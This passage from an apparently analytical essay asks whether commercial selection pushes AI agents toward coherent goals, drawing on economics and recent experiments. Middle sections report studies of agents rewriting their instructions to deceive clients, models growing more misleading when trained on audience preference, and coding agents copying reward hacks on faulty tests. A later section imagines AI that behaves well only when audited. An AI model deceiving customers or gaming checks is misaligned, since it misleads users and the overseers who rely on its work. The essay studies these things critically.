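Suppose *V\** is $10 and *ε* is $0.50. An agent that bids $11 loses an average of at least $1 each time it wins and eventually goes bankrupt. If the highest lasting bid is $6, a good newcomer can bid a little more and still make a profit, so bids rise until they are between $9.50 and $10. No agent has to know what its work is worth, because its bid never changes.

This is close to what Enke claimed about firms, and it needs similar conditions. Whenever bids are too low, there must be some chance that a nearly ideal agent will appear. That assumption supplies the variety that Winter said selection could not create. Average payoffs must also stay constant. But an agent's payoff depends on what the next agent bids, and those bids change as the population changes. Selection ran into a related problem in Blume and Easley's economies, where the growth of some firms changed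 the prices that others faced. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the process takes.

In a test on mathematical problems, a population of agents built on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 15.9% to 57% in its best run, but its average across runs was 43.9%. The same model answering alone, with no limit on its role or the length of its answers, scored 51.9%, so it would usually have done better than the population.

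The evidence is stronger for financial research, where agents answered questions about company filings. The researchers also removed parts of that system to see which ones mattered.

| Version of the system | Average score | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65% |
| No auctions | 48% | 58.5% |
| No copying of rich agents | 33.5% | 60% |
| No amending of failed agents | 26% | 40% |
| One agent with all the tools | 45% | 45% |

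Selection and learning both contributed to the results. Copying rich agents is selection, while revising a failed prompt in light of its mistakes is closer to learning. Removing the revision step reduced performance more than removing the copying did. The auctions, the most market-like part of the design, made the smallest difference.

Qi and colleagues didn't measure whether any agent had coherent goals, but one of their tests bears on the question indirectly. They added a generalist with access to all four research tools to a population of specialists that had one tool each. The generalist multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single agent, while some types of specialist grew to between five and eight agents. So a market can reward agents that do one narrow thing well. The population answered the questions together, but an agent that only searches company filings makes few choices that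 could show whether it is consistent across different kinds of task.

### Training on what an audience prefers

Developers can also use the market's response to change the model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and another model simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages that the majority preferred. The table shows a second version, in which they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

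In the table, harm means misrepresenting the product in sales pitches and spreading disinformation in the other two tasks. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each message was harmful. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's.

| Model and task | Win rate | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
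| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm increased in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One model began to claim that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. The improvement in persuasion carried over to human readers. In a test of Llama's sales pitches, people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

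The relative increases sound larger than the absolute ones. For example, the 14% rise in deceptive marketing that El and Zou report in their summary is Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The pattern also varies by model and task. Qwen became more misleading in sales but barely more persuasive, and Llama became more persuasive on social media while spreading less disinformation. Persuasion and dishonesty seem correlated in most of these cases, but much more loosely than length and accuracy in the arithmetic markets.

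The result came from learning. The audience chose between messages, but no model was driven out of the market or copied more than another. A company that trained its sales agent this way could get the same result without competitors, as long as it had customers to learn from. El and Zou tested for particular harms but did not test whether the model's goals were coherent.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

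In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents with different private strengths and weaknesses tried to win over a client, played by GPT-4o, that saw only what they said. An auditor, also GPT-4o, compared their statements with the facts. An agent could then review the session and rewrite its own instructions to do better next time, but its weights did not change.

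When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, the six models at first won 2–10% of contracts. After rewriting their instructions, they won 20–48%. The share of turns containing deception also rose for every model, from 36–64% to 48–78%.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a term for a strategy that rare alternatives cannot displace once a population has adopted it. Their experiment can't show that, because the agents changed only through individual learning. Each agent rewrote its instructions once, and none multiplied or disappeared.

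The agents were already telling at least one falsehood in 84–94% of sessions before the rewriting, and this rose to 90–98% afterward. We don't know how much of their success came from lying, because the rewriting could have improved their bids in other ways. A control in which agents rewrote their instructions without seeing how the session had gone would help, as the neutral control did in the arithmetic experiment.

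The researchers also guided some agents toward honesty, but these agents were still not very honest. One of them, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, won every contract. By the paper's count, it made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with a little under four when agents rewrote their instructions without guidance. Its success is therefore not good evidence that honesty helps agents win contracts.

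Ying and colleagues came somewhat closer than the other researchers to testing consistency across tasks. They took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Deceptive strategies won every contract for two of the models, and the honesty-guided strategy won 67% for one of those two. A way of bidding can therefore be useful in many settings, but the results don't measure how coherent an agent's goals are, because the agent may weigh money, time or honesty differently in each setting.

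### Copying a teammate's cheat

Alchian expected firms to copy whatever seemed to work for others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this kind of imitation in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could still cheat by writing code that recognized the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

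Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that could read a record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating spread by imitation alone, since the model's weights never changed and nobody removed the honest agents or copied the ones that cheated.

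Two things probably contributed to the copying. The label may have acted as permission, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The cheat also gave agents their only example of code that passed every test, which may be why copying remained high. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

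Some agents cheated without an example to copy. Telling lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat. Once cheating had started, it could spread without any sign of approval. In networks of 256 agents without labels, 11% of agents cheated in the round after one cheater was planted, and 30% did three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat with no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

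Cheating spread through these populations by imitation within a few rounds, but it did not persist well. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated 70% of the time on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 submissions on the second problem followed the rule. Selection can have little effect on a practice that disappears when the conversation ends, even if the practice spreads quickly.

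The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Customers who cared about this could choose models accordingly, so commercial selection has at least some variation to act on.

Vaid didn't measure whether the models' goals were coherent, and the results could have more than one explanation. A model that obeys a rule when alone but breaks it after reading a teammate's code may have no stable goal. Or it may have the same goal in both cases, to get its work accepted, and learn from the record how to do that. A researcher could test which explanation is right by varying how much an agent had to give up to get its work accepted and checking whether it made the same tradeoff across tasks.

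## Whether customers reward coherent goals

The argument that commerce will produce coherent agents assumes that incoherent agents earn less. The office buyer that valued an hour differently for flights and for printing wasted $90, but customers will drop such an agent only if they notice the waste and can get something better. They may care more about whether the agent follows their instructions.

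### Why businesses might want agents with goals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has given an economic reason to expect goal-directed systems. People want powerful AI to help them achieve their goals, so it would be natural for them to build systems that pursue goals. Such systems can also find methods that nobody had thought of. Shah's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised expert players.

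Shah added that this argument is about the person and the AI system together. A shop owner could decide each morning what an agent should do, and the agent could plan no further than that evening. Together they would pursue the owner's long-term goals, although the agent had none of its own. This arrangement may not last. If the agent became much more intelligent than the owner, the owner would probably do better to delegate most decisions to it. A shop that waits for its owner's approval may also lose business to one that doesn't.

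A later defense of the economic argument, written in response to Katja Grace, uses a weaker definition of "goal-directed", under which a system qualifies if it brings about some objective fairly reliably, whatever happens inside it. Customers clearly pay for systems that do this. Competition also makes objectives harder, according to the response. An agent that places election ads may only need to do it well until the other party has one too, and then it has to beat that agent. A system that reliably achieves something nobody has achieved before has to find a new way to do it.

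This is a good argument that customers will pay for reliability, but an agent can be reliable without being coherent, like the office buyer.

### Reliable agents without coherent goals

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) argues that economic pressure may leave AI systems well short of full coherence. No physical system can do enough computation to maximize utility exactly, so every real agent only approximates it, and Grace argues that a wide range of useful systems hardly approximate it at all. One example is a machine with a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". With enough rules it could tidy a house every day, but it wouldn't look for new ways to keep the house tidy, and nothing in it would push it to become more coherent.

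Grace also suggested that customers might prefer such a machine because any mistake in an agent's instructions matters more if the agent pursues them to the limit. An owner who asks for a tidy house but forgets to mention the children's drawings may prefer the agent with the rules. As minor evidence, Grace observed that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, a forum version of the essay, Grace made a similar point about corporations, which are powerful and clearly pursue goals, though nobody assumes those goals are coherent.

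Shah argued in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that a system that might cause a catastrophe is less economically efficient for that reason. Shah conceded that people might build it anyway, because they underestimated the danger or were racing each other. The danger also affects customers' choices only if it falls on them. Grace expected businesses to choose more agency than is good for society, because other people would bear some of the harm.

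One reader of the response to Grace replied that commerce favors power that customers can direct. Modern cars are much more powerful than early ones but also safer, because brakes and other safety technology improved even faster than engines. This argument, like Boudry and Friederich's aviation example, applies to products whose failures customers can see.

In another online discussion, a participant suggested that agents with limited aims make better partners in long-term contracts. A landlord who wants enough rent to live comfortably will probably keep a good tenant, while one who wants as much money as possible will break the lease as soon as that is profitable, which the tenant can't easily predict. Someone else asked whether companies that seek money without limit end up richer than others. Nobody answered with data, although the selection argument depends on the answer.

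However, an agent with limited aims can still be coherent. For example, an agent that values each dollar up to $5,000 a month and none beyond that has a valid utility function. If businesses come to prefer such agents, the market will have selected against unlimited aims but may still have selected for coherent ones.

### Paying to go round in a circle

The best-known argument that incoherence costs money is the *money pump*, in which an agent with circular preferences keeps paying to get back to where it started. In Gustafsson's (2022) version, the agent trades A for C and C for B at no cost, then pays a small sum to trade B for A.

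Suppose the agent earns $100 a day and loses $1 each time it completes the cycle. One cycle a day costs it 1% of its earnings. To make it lose money overall, someone has to find the cycle and run it more than 100 times a day, or about once every 14 minutes. A program could do that easily. But the agent's owner might notice that it had bought the same printer 100 times in a day, and could stop the losses without changing its circular preferences by limiting it to one printer a month.

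Philosophers have suggested that an agent could avoid the money pump by looking ahead or by sticking to a plan. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that foresight blocks only the standard version, that other versions work on agents with foresight, and that sticking to a plan has problems of its own. These replies matter for whether circular preferences are irrational. For commercial selection, it is enough that the agent keeps its money, even if a philosopher would criticize how it does so.

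*There are no coherence theorems* points out that the theorem connecting coherent preferences to expected utility does not involve exploitation. Money-pump arguments are separate from the theorem, and their conclusion is that an incoherent agent *can* be led into a series of bad trades. A market removes the agent only if somebody leads it into those trades.

### When exploitation removes an agent

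Whether exploiting a weakness in an agent's preferences is profitable depends on how many agents share it. Suppose an exploiter spends $500 to find a cycle in an agent's preferences and gains $1 each round. If the owner stops the agent after 20 rounds, the exploiter loses $480. If 1,000 copies of the agent have the same preferences, the exploiter can collect $20,000 for the same $500. This makes AI agents more vulnerable than people, whose odd preferences are rarely identical.

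Competition can protect agents with incoherent goals. If several dealers know that an agent will pay $1 to swap B for A, one can win the trade by asking 90 cents, another by asking 80, and so on until the price barely covers the cost of the swap. Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved a general result of this kind in *Safety in Markets*. In their model of a competitive economy, consumers may have unusual preferences over time and wrong beliefs about their own future behavior, but none makes a series of trades that simply leaves them with less. A monopolist could exploit the same consumers. In an earlier version, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only for people who misjudge their own future behavior. For example, an agent might pay for an annual software plan in January, fail to predict that it will want a different one, and pay again to switch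 in February.

Competition among the people who trade with an incoherent agent reduces its losses. This is a problem for the selection argument, which relies on competition to punish incoherence. Competition among the agent's rivals does make a given loss more dangerous. If rivals have cut the agent's profit from $100 a day to 50 cents, a single cycle a day turns the profit into a loss. An incoherent agent is in most danger when it has many close rivals and has to buy everything from one seller.

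Otherwise the loss may be tolerable. Alchian's standard is relative, so an agent that loses $1 a day to a cycle can survive if its rivals waste as much on other mistakes. The grocery chains with uniform prices have lasted for decades while apparently giving up more than 1% of revenue.

A customer may also be unable to detect a loss of this size. Suppose the daily earnings of two agents each have a standard deviation of $20, and one earns $1 a day more on average. A customer running one of each would need about 3,200 days, or almost nine years, before the expected gap was twice its standard error. A developer running 1,000 copies of each could detect the gap in just over three days. Selection against small inconsistencies is therefore more likely to come from developers testing many copies than from individual customers.

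Losing money does not guarantee that an agent will become coherent. Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. Grace guesses that such attempts fail less often than they succeed, but isn't sure.

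### Waste without an exploiter

Inconsistent buyers can also waste money when no one is exploiting them. Suppose coffee costs $1 a bag and tea $2 in March, and the prices are reversed in April. An office agent buys two bags of coffee and four of tea in March, then four of coffee and two of tea in April, spending $10 each time. Each order would have cost $8 in the other month. If the office could store the bags, it could have bought the same 12 bags for $16 instead of $20 by swapping the two orders.

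*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum) uses this difference to measure how serious an inconsistency is. Its index is the money a trader could make by buying each basket when it was cheap and selling it to the consumer when it was expensive, divided by what the consumer spent. In the example, the index is $4 out of $20, or 20%.

Echenique and colleagues examined two years of supermarket purchases by 494 American households and found that 396 were inconsistent at some point. But the amount a trader could extract from an inconsistent household was typically about 6% of its food spending, or $12.80 out of $213 a month, and errors in the recorded prices could account for even that. The trader is hypothetical, and the researchers take no position on whether real ones would drive inconsistent consumers out of the market. Their result does show that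 counting violations can make buyers look much worse than the money at stake suggests.

### Which kind of consistency customers pay for

Customers will pay for consistency *within a task*. If an AI travel agent books a hotel in Lisbon and a flight to Porto, the traveler will discover the mistake and have good reason to avoid that agent. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to train the fault away.

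Consistency *across tasks* is worth less to most customers. If an office rents one agent to book travel and another to buy supplies, neither makes both kinds of choice, and the office could keep its spending consistent by giving both the same spending limit.

Customers also differ in what they want. A law firm may pay $200 to save an hour and a student $8. The most useful model would spend $200 for the firm and $8 for the student, so its purchases would look inconsistent to anyone who didn't know whom it was buying for. Each customer wants the model to be consistent with that customer's goals, so a model with its own fixed view of what an hour is worth would serve most of them worse.

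The same is true of consistency *over time*. A business wants its agent to behave the same way in June as in March, unless the business has changed its mind. If the business's budget shrinks in May, the agent should pay less for an hour from then on. Customers would probably pay to avoid unexplained changes, such as a new version of a model that suddenly spends more. But they also want to be able to change the agent's aims, which might be harder if the agent has a stable goal of its own.

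Customers have a strong reason to favor agents that carry out a task without contradicting themselves, and a weaker reason to favor agents whose choices are consistent across everything they do. An agent counts as goal-coherent in the selection argument only if it meets the second, more demanding standard.

### How consistent AI agents are

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reports that language models can behave in ways consistent with maximizing expected utility. One of its main sources is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), which asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models were more decisive and had fewer circular preferences, and a single utility function predicted their choices more accurately.

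Hadfield and Koh nevertheless thought there was too little evidence for economists to put AI agents into their existing economic models in place of people. They cited work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that challenges the idea that language models have stable preferences. A language model could also have perfectly consistent preferences and still fail to work out which output earns the most profit. An earlier version of Hadfield and Koh's chapter reports that almost all the language models in one set of tests did barely better than guessing on textbook profit-maximization problems. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

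The results also depend on the test. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. On average, its choices fell short of full consistency by 0.3% of its budget, which was better than people did in similar experiments. But a choice between two goods leaves little room for contradictions. Another study in Andrews's review found widespread violations of the expected utility axioms, though models that reasoned longer did substantially better. Telling a model to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist made it less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such findings vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

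*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested 12 models on choices between investments with different returns and risks. Each model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The table shows results for six of the models. A score of 1 is perfect, and the last column measures whether the odds of choosing one investment over another stay the same when a third, plainly worse one is added.

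| Model | No circular rankings | Unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 |

There are few cycles here for a money pump to exploit. A seller who controls the list of options might do better by adding a bad option to make its own product look good, or by listing the product first, since most models also favored one position when two options were identical. Buchanan and Foster found that these effects mostly change how strongly a model prefers an option, rather than which option it prefers. They change its choices only when it is nearly indifferent, so the loss per choice is probably small.

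Every model was risk-averse, but to different degrees. Suppose one investment returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. By Buchanan and Foster's estimates, Qwen 3 (8B) would choose the second and Ministral 3 the first. Both models are fairly consistent, so a customer deciding between them would care mainly about which model's choices better matched their own attitude to risk.

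Models are less consistent when they estimate probabilities. Suppose an agent assigns a 30% chance to a parcel arriving on Monday and a 20% chance to it arriving on Monday or Tuesday. The agent should be willing to buy a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if the parcel arrives on Monday, and to sell a ticket for 20 cents that pays $1 if the parcel arrives on either day. If it makes both trades, it starts 10 cents down and can't win the money back, because whenever it collects $1 on the ticket it bought, it owes $1 on the ticket it sold. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a *Dutch book*.

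The size of the loss depends on how much the agent is allowed to bet. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes that multiplying the stakes multiplies the loss, so the parcel bets would cost $100 at 1,000 times the size. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the most that someone can take when the agent can't lose more than it has. If *D* is the distance between the agent's current forecast and the forecast it should expect to hold after learning more, the largest certain loss, as a share of its wealth, is

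*D* / (1 + *D*)

If an agent now gives a supplier a 60% chance of delivering on time, but its later forecasts will average 50%, then *D* is 0.1 and the agent can lose about 9% of its money. Losing that share every day would ruin the agent, but the inconsistency would hardly matter if its owner never let it bet.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's stock returns, with each question in a separate session. One model gave probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two neighboring ranges of returns, but 81.67% to the two ranges together, which should have been 78.33%. A trader could lock in a profit of about 1.1% of the total stake by betting equal amounts on all three. The average profit across models ranged from 0.2% for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details could make a model's inconsistency about ten times worse.

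Nobody could trade against these forecasts, so the profits only measure inconsistency. They don't directly measure how good a forecast is. For example, a model that was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent.

Still, the models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Customers who choose accurate models may therefore also be selecting for coherence without intending to. This selection would be weak if customers had only this much data, because only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in accuracy, while 101 differed clearly in coherence. The outcomes may also have been in some models' training data.

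### Where the consistency comes from

A model can be consistent for reasons unrelated to which agents customers kept. Hadfield and Koh point out that language models learn from economics textbooks and accounts of how people behave in markets. A model trained on thousands of explanations of why circular preferences are foolish may avoid them in a test. The trend in *Utility Engineering* suggests that a model's size also affects how consistent it is.

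Training methods can also push models toward consistency. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use its scores to adjust the language model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the usual kind of reward model assumes a consistent ranking. It gives each answer a single number, so if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. The language model may still contradict itself after training on these scores.

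*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 for circular preferences. Most had none, and all the exceptions were versions trained to chat and follow instructions, which are closer to what customers use. If commercial pressure to make models useful also made them more consistent, we would expect the opposite. But this early result covers only one family of fairly old models.

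Developers can also deliberately train models to have consistent preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) toward two attitudes to risk, one nearly neutral and one more cautious, and its choices closely matched both targets. Andrews proposes penalizing incoherent answers during training. Because the penalty would not specify the model's goals, it could produce a model that pursued bad goals consistently.

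Commercial pressure could indirectly explain some of AI models' consistency. Customers pay for more capable models, so developers build larger ones that reason for longer, and these happen to be more consistent. Developers might also adopt Andrews's penalty because customers complain about contradictory advice. To find out whether customers reward consistency itself, a researcher could offer businesses two agents that are equally accurate, fast and cheap but differ in how consistently they spend money across tasks, and see which one the businesses keep.

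## Whether selected behavior shows a goal inside the agent

Suppose businesses kept only the agents that spent money consistently across tasks, until nearly every agent in use did so. The agents would then act as if they had coherent goals. To actually have such goals, each agent would need something inside it that represents what it is trying to achieve and chooses actions to achieve it. Alchian could ignore whether firms had such goals, because in his account a firm's motives don't affect its survival. The question matters more for AI agents, because an agent with a goal may keep pursuing it in situations where no customer has tried the agent.

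### Harm without a goal

The online essay *Unconscious Economics* describes three ways incentives affect how people behave. Suppose salespeople earn a commission on every sale and lose nothing when customers complain. Some exaggerate on purpose because they want the money. Others repeat whatever worked last week and drift into exaggeration without deciding to. Even if nobody changes, those who naturally exaggerate sell more and rise to positions where they set the sales policy. They may then sincerely choose the policy that sounds most reasonable to them. The essay suggests that unconscious learning and selection may matter more than deliberate scheming, although economics courses cover them much less.

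A later review of the essay applied this to AI safety. It argued that selection would often produce the harmful behavior many people fear from AI systems with goals, even in systems built without them. Building systems without goals is a common response to that fear. For example, a company could use a collection of narrow AI services instead of one agent, or a developer could try to keep training from producing an *inner optimizer*, a trained system that itself searches for actions that achieve some goal.

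Suppose a streaming company tries 200 scripts for the chatbot that handles cancellations, and each month it copies the scripts that lose the fewest subscribers. A script that cancels promptly will lose more subscribers than one that asks so many questions that people give up on cancelling. After a year, the surviving scripts may obstruct customers as skillfully as scripts designed to do so, though neither the chatbot nor the staff ever had that aim. Using a chatbot with no goals would not prevent this, because the obstruction comes from how the company measures success.

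A system with an inner optimizer could misbehave in ways that a system without one would not, so the reviewer's claim that they would misbehave identically is too strong. The surviving scripts contain only tricks that some script has already tried. A chatbot with the goal of keeping subscribers and the ability to plan might invent a new trick or behave well whenever an auditor was watching. Building chatbots without such goals could therefore prevent some harms, but not those that selection has already had a chance to reward.

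A reader of the original essay drew a similar lesson for people: "One cannot have model-free integrity." Good intentions don't stop selection, so someone who wants to resist a bad incentive has to work out what it rewards. The streaming company would likewise have to look at how its most successful scripts affect customers.

The reviewer also thought economists still lacked a good general theory of such effects, because Nelson and Winter had modeled only competing firms and relied heavily on simulations. The reviewer overlooked Blume and Easley's theorems, but those are also about firms and investors, so they don't cover chatbot scripts.

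### Shops that add 25% to cost

It is also a mistake to infer from maximizing behavior that there must be a maximizer. Suppose a shop pays $10 for an item, and each 1% rise in its price cuts sales by about 5%. By the formula that DellaVigna and Gentzkow used for grocery chains, the best price is

*P* = $10 × 5 / (5 − 1) = $12.50

which is a markup of 25%. One shop works this out every week from its sales records. Another adds 25% because the previous owner did. Like the raspberry farmers who all grew 70 packs for different reasons, they make the same profit, so competition can't favor either one unless the calculation costs something.

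Now suppose that a rival closes and customers become less sensitive to price, so that the elasticity falls from 5 to 3. The best markup is now 50%. If sales are proportional to *P*^(−*e*), where *e* is the elasticity, profit is proportional to

(*P* − 10) × *P*^(−*e*)

and the shop that always adds 25% earns about 14% less than the shop that calculates. As Winter pointed out, such a change would remove the inferior rule only if it were large and lasted long enough.

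Even then, the surviving shop doesn't have to calculate its markup. It could follow two inherited rules, adding 25% when the elasticity is 4 or more and 50% when it is lower. The table shows how much of the highest possible profit each set of rules earns.

| Elasticity | Best markup | Always add 25% | Add 25% or 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 33% | 97% | 97% |
| 3 | 50% | 86% | 100% |
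| 2 | 100% | 64% | 89% |

If the elasticity is only ever 5 or 3, the shop with two rules does exactly as well as the one that calculates. A third rule for an elasticity of 2 would remove most of the remaining difference. Each new condition a shop survives rules out some simple habits, but a longer list of habits can still explain its behavior.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, produced the same ambiguity in a small language model. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a suggestion from "another person", which was right from 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the condition. A model that copied every suggestion in the 90% condition would score 90%, and someone who saw only that score might conclude that it could do arithmetic.

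Soubki and colleagues tested whether models were calculating answers or copying suggestions by asking each of 512 test questions twice, with a different wrong suggestion each time. A model that works out the answer should ignore both. Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Even when suggestions are right only half the time, copying them is twice as accurate as guessing among four options.

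They call copying a *hitchhiker trait*, because it spread without the reward ever targeting it. They also showed that George Price's equation applies to this kind of training, with all the answers that the model might give as the population. If *s* measures the trait in an answer and *w* is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability, then

change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *s*)

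Suppose half of a model's answers copy the suggestion, and an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9. The covariance is 0.05, and the share of copied answers rises from 50% to 55%. The equation doesn't include the reason an answer copies the suggestion, so the result would be the same if the model trusted other people, wanted to please them, or had only learned to repeat a letter from the question.

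### Explaining behavior from outside

In 1994 the political theorists Debra Satz and John Ferejohn argued that economists can often do without claims about what goes on in people's heads. They call their position moderate externalism (summarized in Protevi 2016, *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*). They accept that people have beliefs and desires, but they think that in some settings a person's circumstances explain more. Many different combinations of beliefs and desires could lead managers to maximize profit, so an economist can predict that a firm will do so without knowing which combination its managers have. The firm would still maximize profit if new managers replaced them.

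Satz and Ferejohn thought this kind of explanation works best when scarcity leaves people few choices. Political parties, which compete for office, are more predictable than individual voters. Peasants on the edge of starvation avoid risk because one bad harvest could kill them. In these cases, the environment selects for any psychology compatible with its constraints.

This makes success at predicting behavior poor evidence about motives. The harsher the competition, the better the as-if assumption predicts, and the less we can learn from a survivor's behavior about what is inside it. Protevi warns against taking a theory that works under severe constraints and reading it back into human psychology. The same warning applies to an AI agent in a market that eliminates any agent that wastes a dollar. We would learn more about its goals from the choices it makes when it could choose differently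 without penalty.

According to Ferejohn's *Rational Choice Theory and Social Explanation* (2002), Philip Pettit objected that a genuine causal explanation of what people do has to follow how they deliberate, in the concepts their culture gives them. But the two kinds of explanation can answer different questions. Competition may explain why most shops in a town mark up their goods by about 25%, while a particular owner's respect for her father may explain why she does.

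Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, also described a case between always maximizing and acting only from habit. People usually help a friend or return a phone call because it is the normal thing to do, without thinking of their own interests. But if this becomes too costly, "alarm bells" ring and they start to calculate. Pettit calls their self-interest *virtual* because it has no effect on most of their actions but would guide them if the costs rose too high.

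He compares a virtual goal to posts beside the path of a rolling ball. As long as the ball rolls straight, it never touches the posts, so they don't explain why it started or why it is still moving, but they explain why it would return to its path after a push. In the same way, a virtual goal explains how well a habit withstands disturbance, even if the goal had no part in starting the habit.

A shop could work like this, adding 25% out of habit and recalculating whenever something seems wrong. But the alarm might not go off when it should. Suppose the elasticity falls from 5 to 3, and the shop still sells as many items as before at $12.50. Its profit hasn't changed, so the owner gets no sign that a price of $15 would bring in 16% more profit. Pettit lists several things that could set off an alarm, such as an unfamiliar situation, a bad past experience, or seeing similar people do better.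 If a rival raised its price and prospered, the owner might notice and recalculate. Competition can therefore bring a dormant goal into use as well as remove firms that lack one.

An AI agent might also follow learned habits in nearly all of its work and act on a goal only when those habits fail. Its customers could use it for years without noticing any difference between it and an agent that had only the habits.

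### Does coherence imply a goal?

The theorems about expected utility show that an agent with coherent preferences acts as if it were maximizing some utility function. Rohin Shah has argued that they don't show that an intelligent agent must have goals in the ordinary sense, because a utility function that can depend on everything that ever happens can fit any behavior. A robot that twitches at random maximizes a function that gives a value of 1 to the history in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. Even the buyer in the money pump might prefer a history in which it pays for three swaps and ends up with its old printer.

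A meaningful conclusion requires restricting what the agent can value. Commerce does this to some extent, because customers pay for results such as cheap flights and working printers, not for a particular sequence of movements. But the conclusion then depends on what customers want, which can't be derived from the theorem alone.

One reader replied to Shah that physical limits let us infer a goal from behavior. An arbitrary policy would need a table listing what to do after every possible history, and no machine could store it. For example, if each step of a project can turn out in three ways, a project with 20 steps has about 3.5 billion possible histories. A project with 170 steps has more possible histories than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real agent needs a more compact way to choose its actions, such as planning how to reach a goal.

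Shah partly agreed, because this resembles the argument that goal-directed systems are efficient, but pointed out that the twitching robot is also physically possible. Another compact alternative is an agent that follows short rules based only on the current step and its outcome, which would need just 510 rules for the 170-step project. The storage limit rules out a complete table but doesn't show that the agent has a goal.

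The same reader compared a highly capable agent without goals to someone who understands mathematics but thinks that 2 + 2 = 5. Shah answered that we can reasonably expect a capable AI system to have logically coherent beliefs, but that expecting it to have a goal is quite different. For example, an agent could predict flight prices correctly without wanting anyone to fly.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, gave the name *convergent rationality thesis* to the stronger idea that AI systems become more rational, or more like agents, as they become more capable. The main argument for it is that the simplest system that succeeds at a sufficiently complex task may be one that pursues a goal, so training is likely to find such a system. In Krueger's example, a system can consider only a narrow range of hypotheses. If the thesis is right, the system would tend to widen that range given enough computing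 power and experience, perhaps by acquiring resources or modifying itself.

Shah thought something like the thesis was probably true, but mainly for the economic reason: nobody knows how to build a superintelligent system that helps people achieve their goals without having goals of its own. Krueger meant the thesis to be separate from what people deliberately build. Shah wasn't sure what would then be left of it, and Krueger agreed that it was not yet precise enough to accept or reject. The argument from commercial selection avoids part of this problem because it specifies a process, but its proponents still have to show that the process rewards having goals and not just producing good results.

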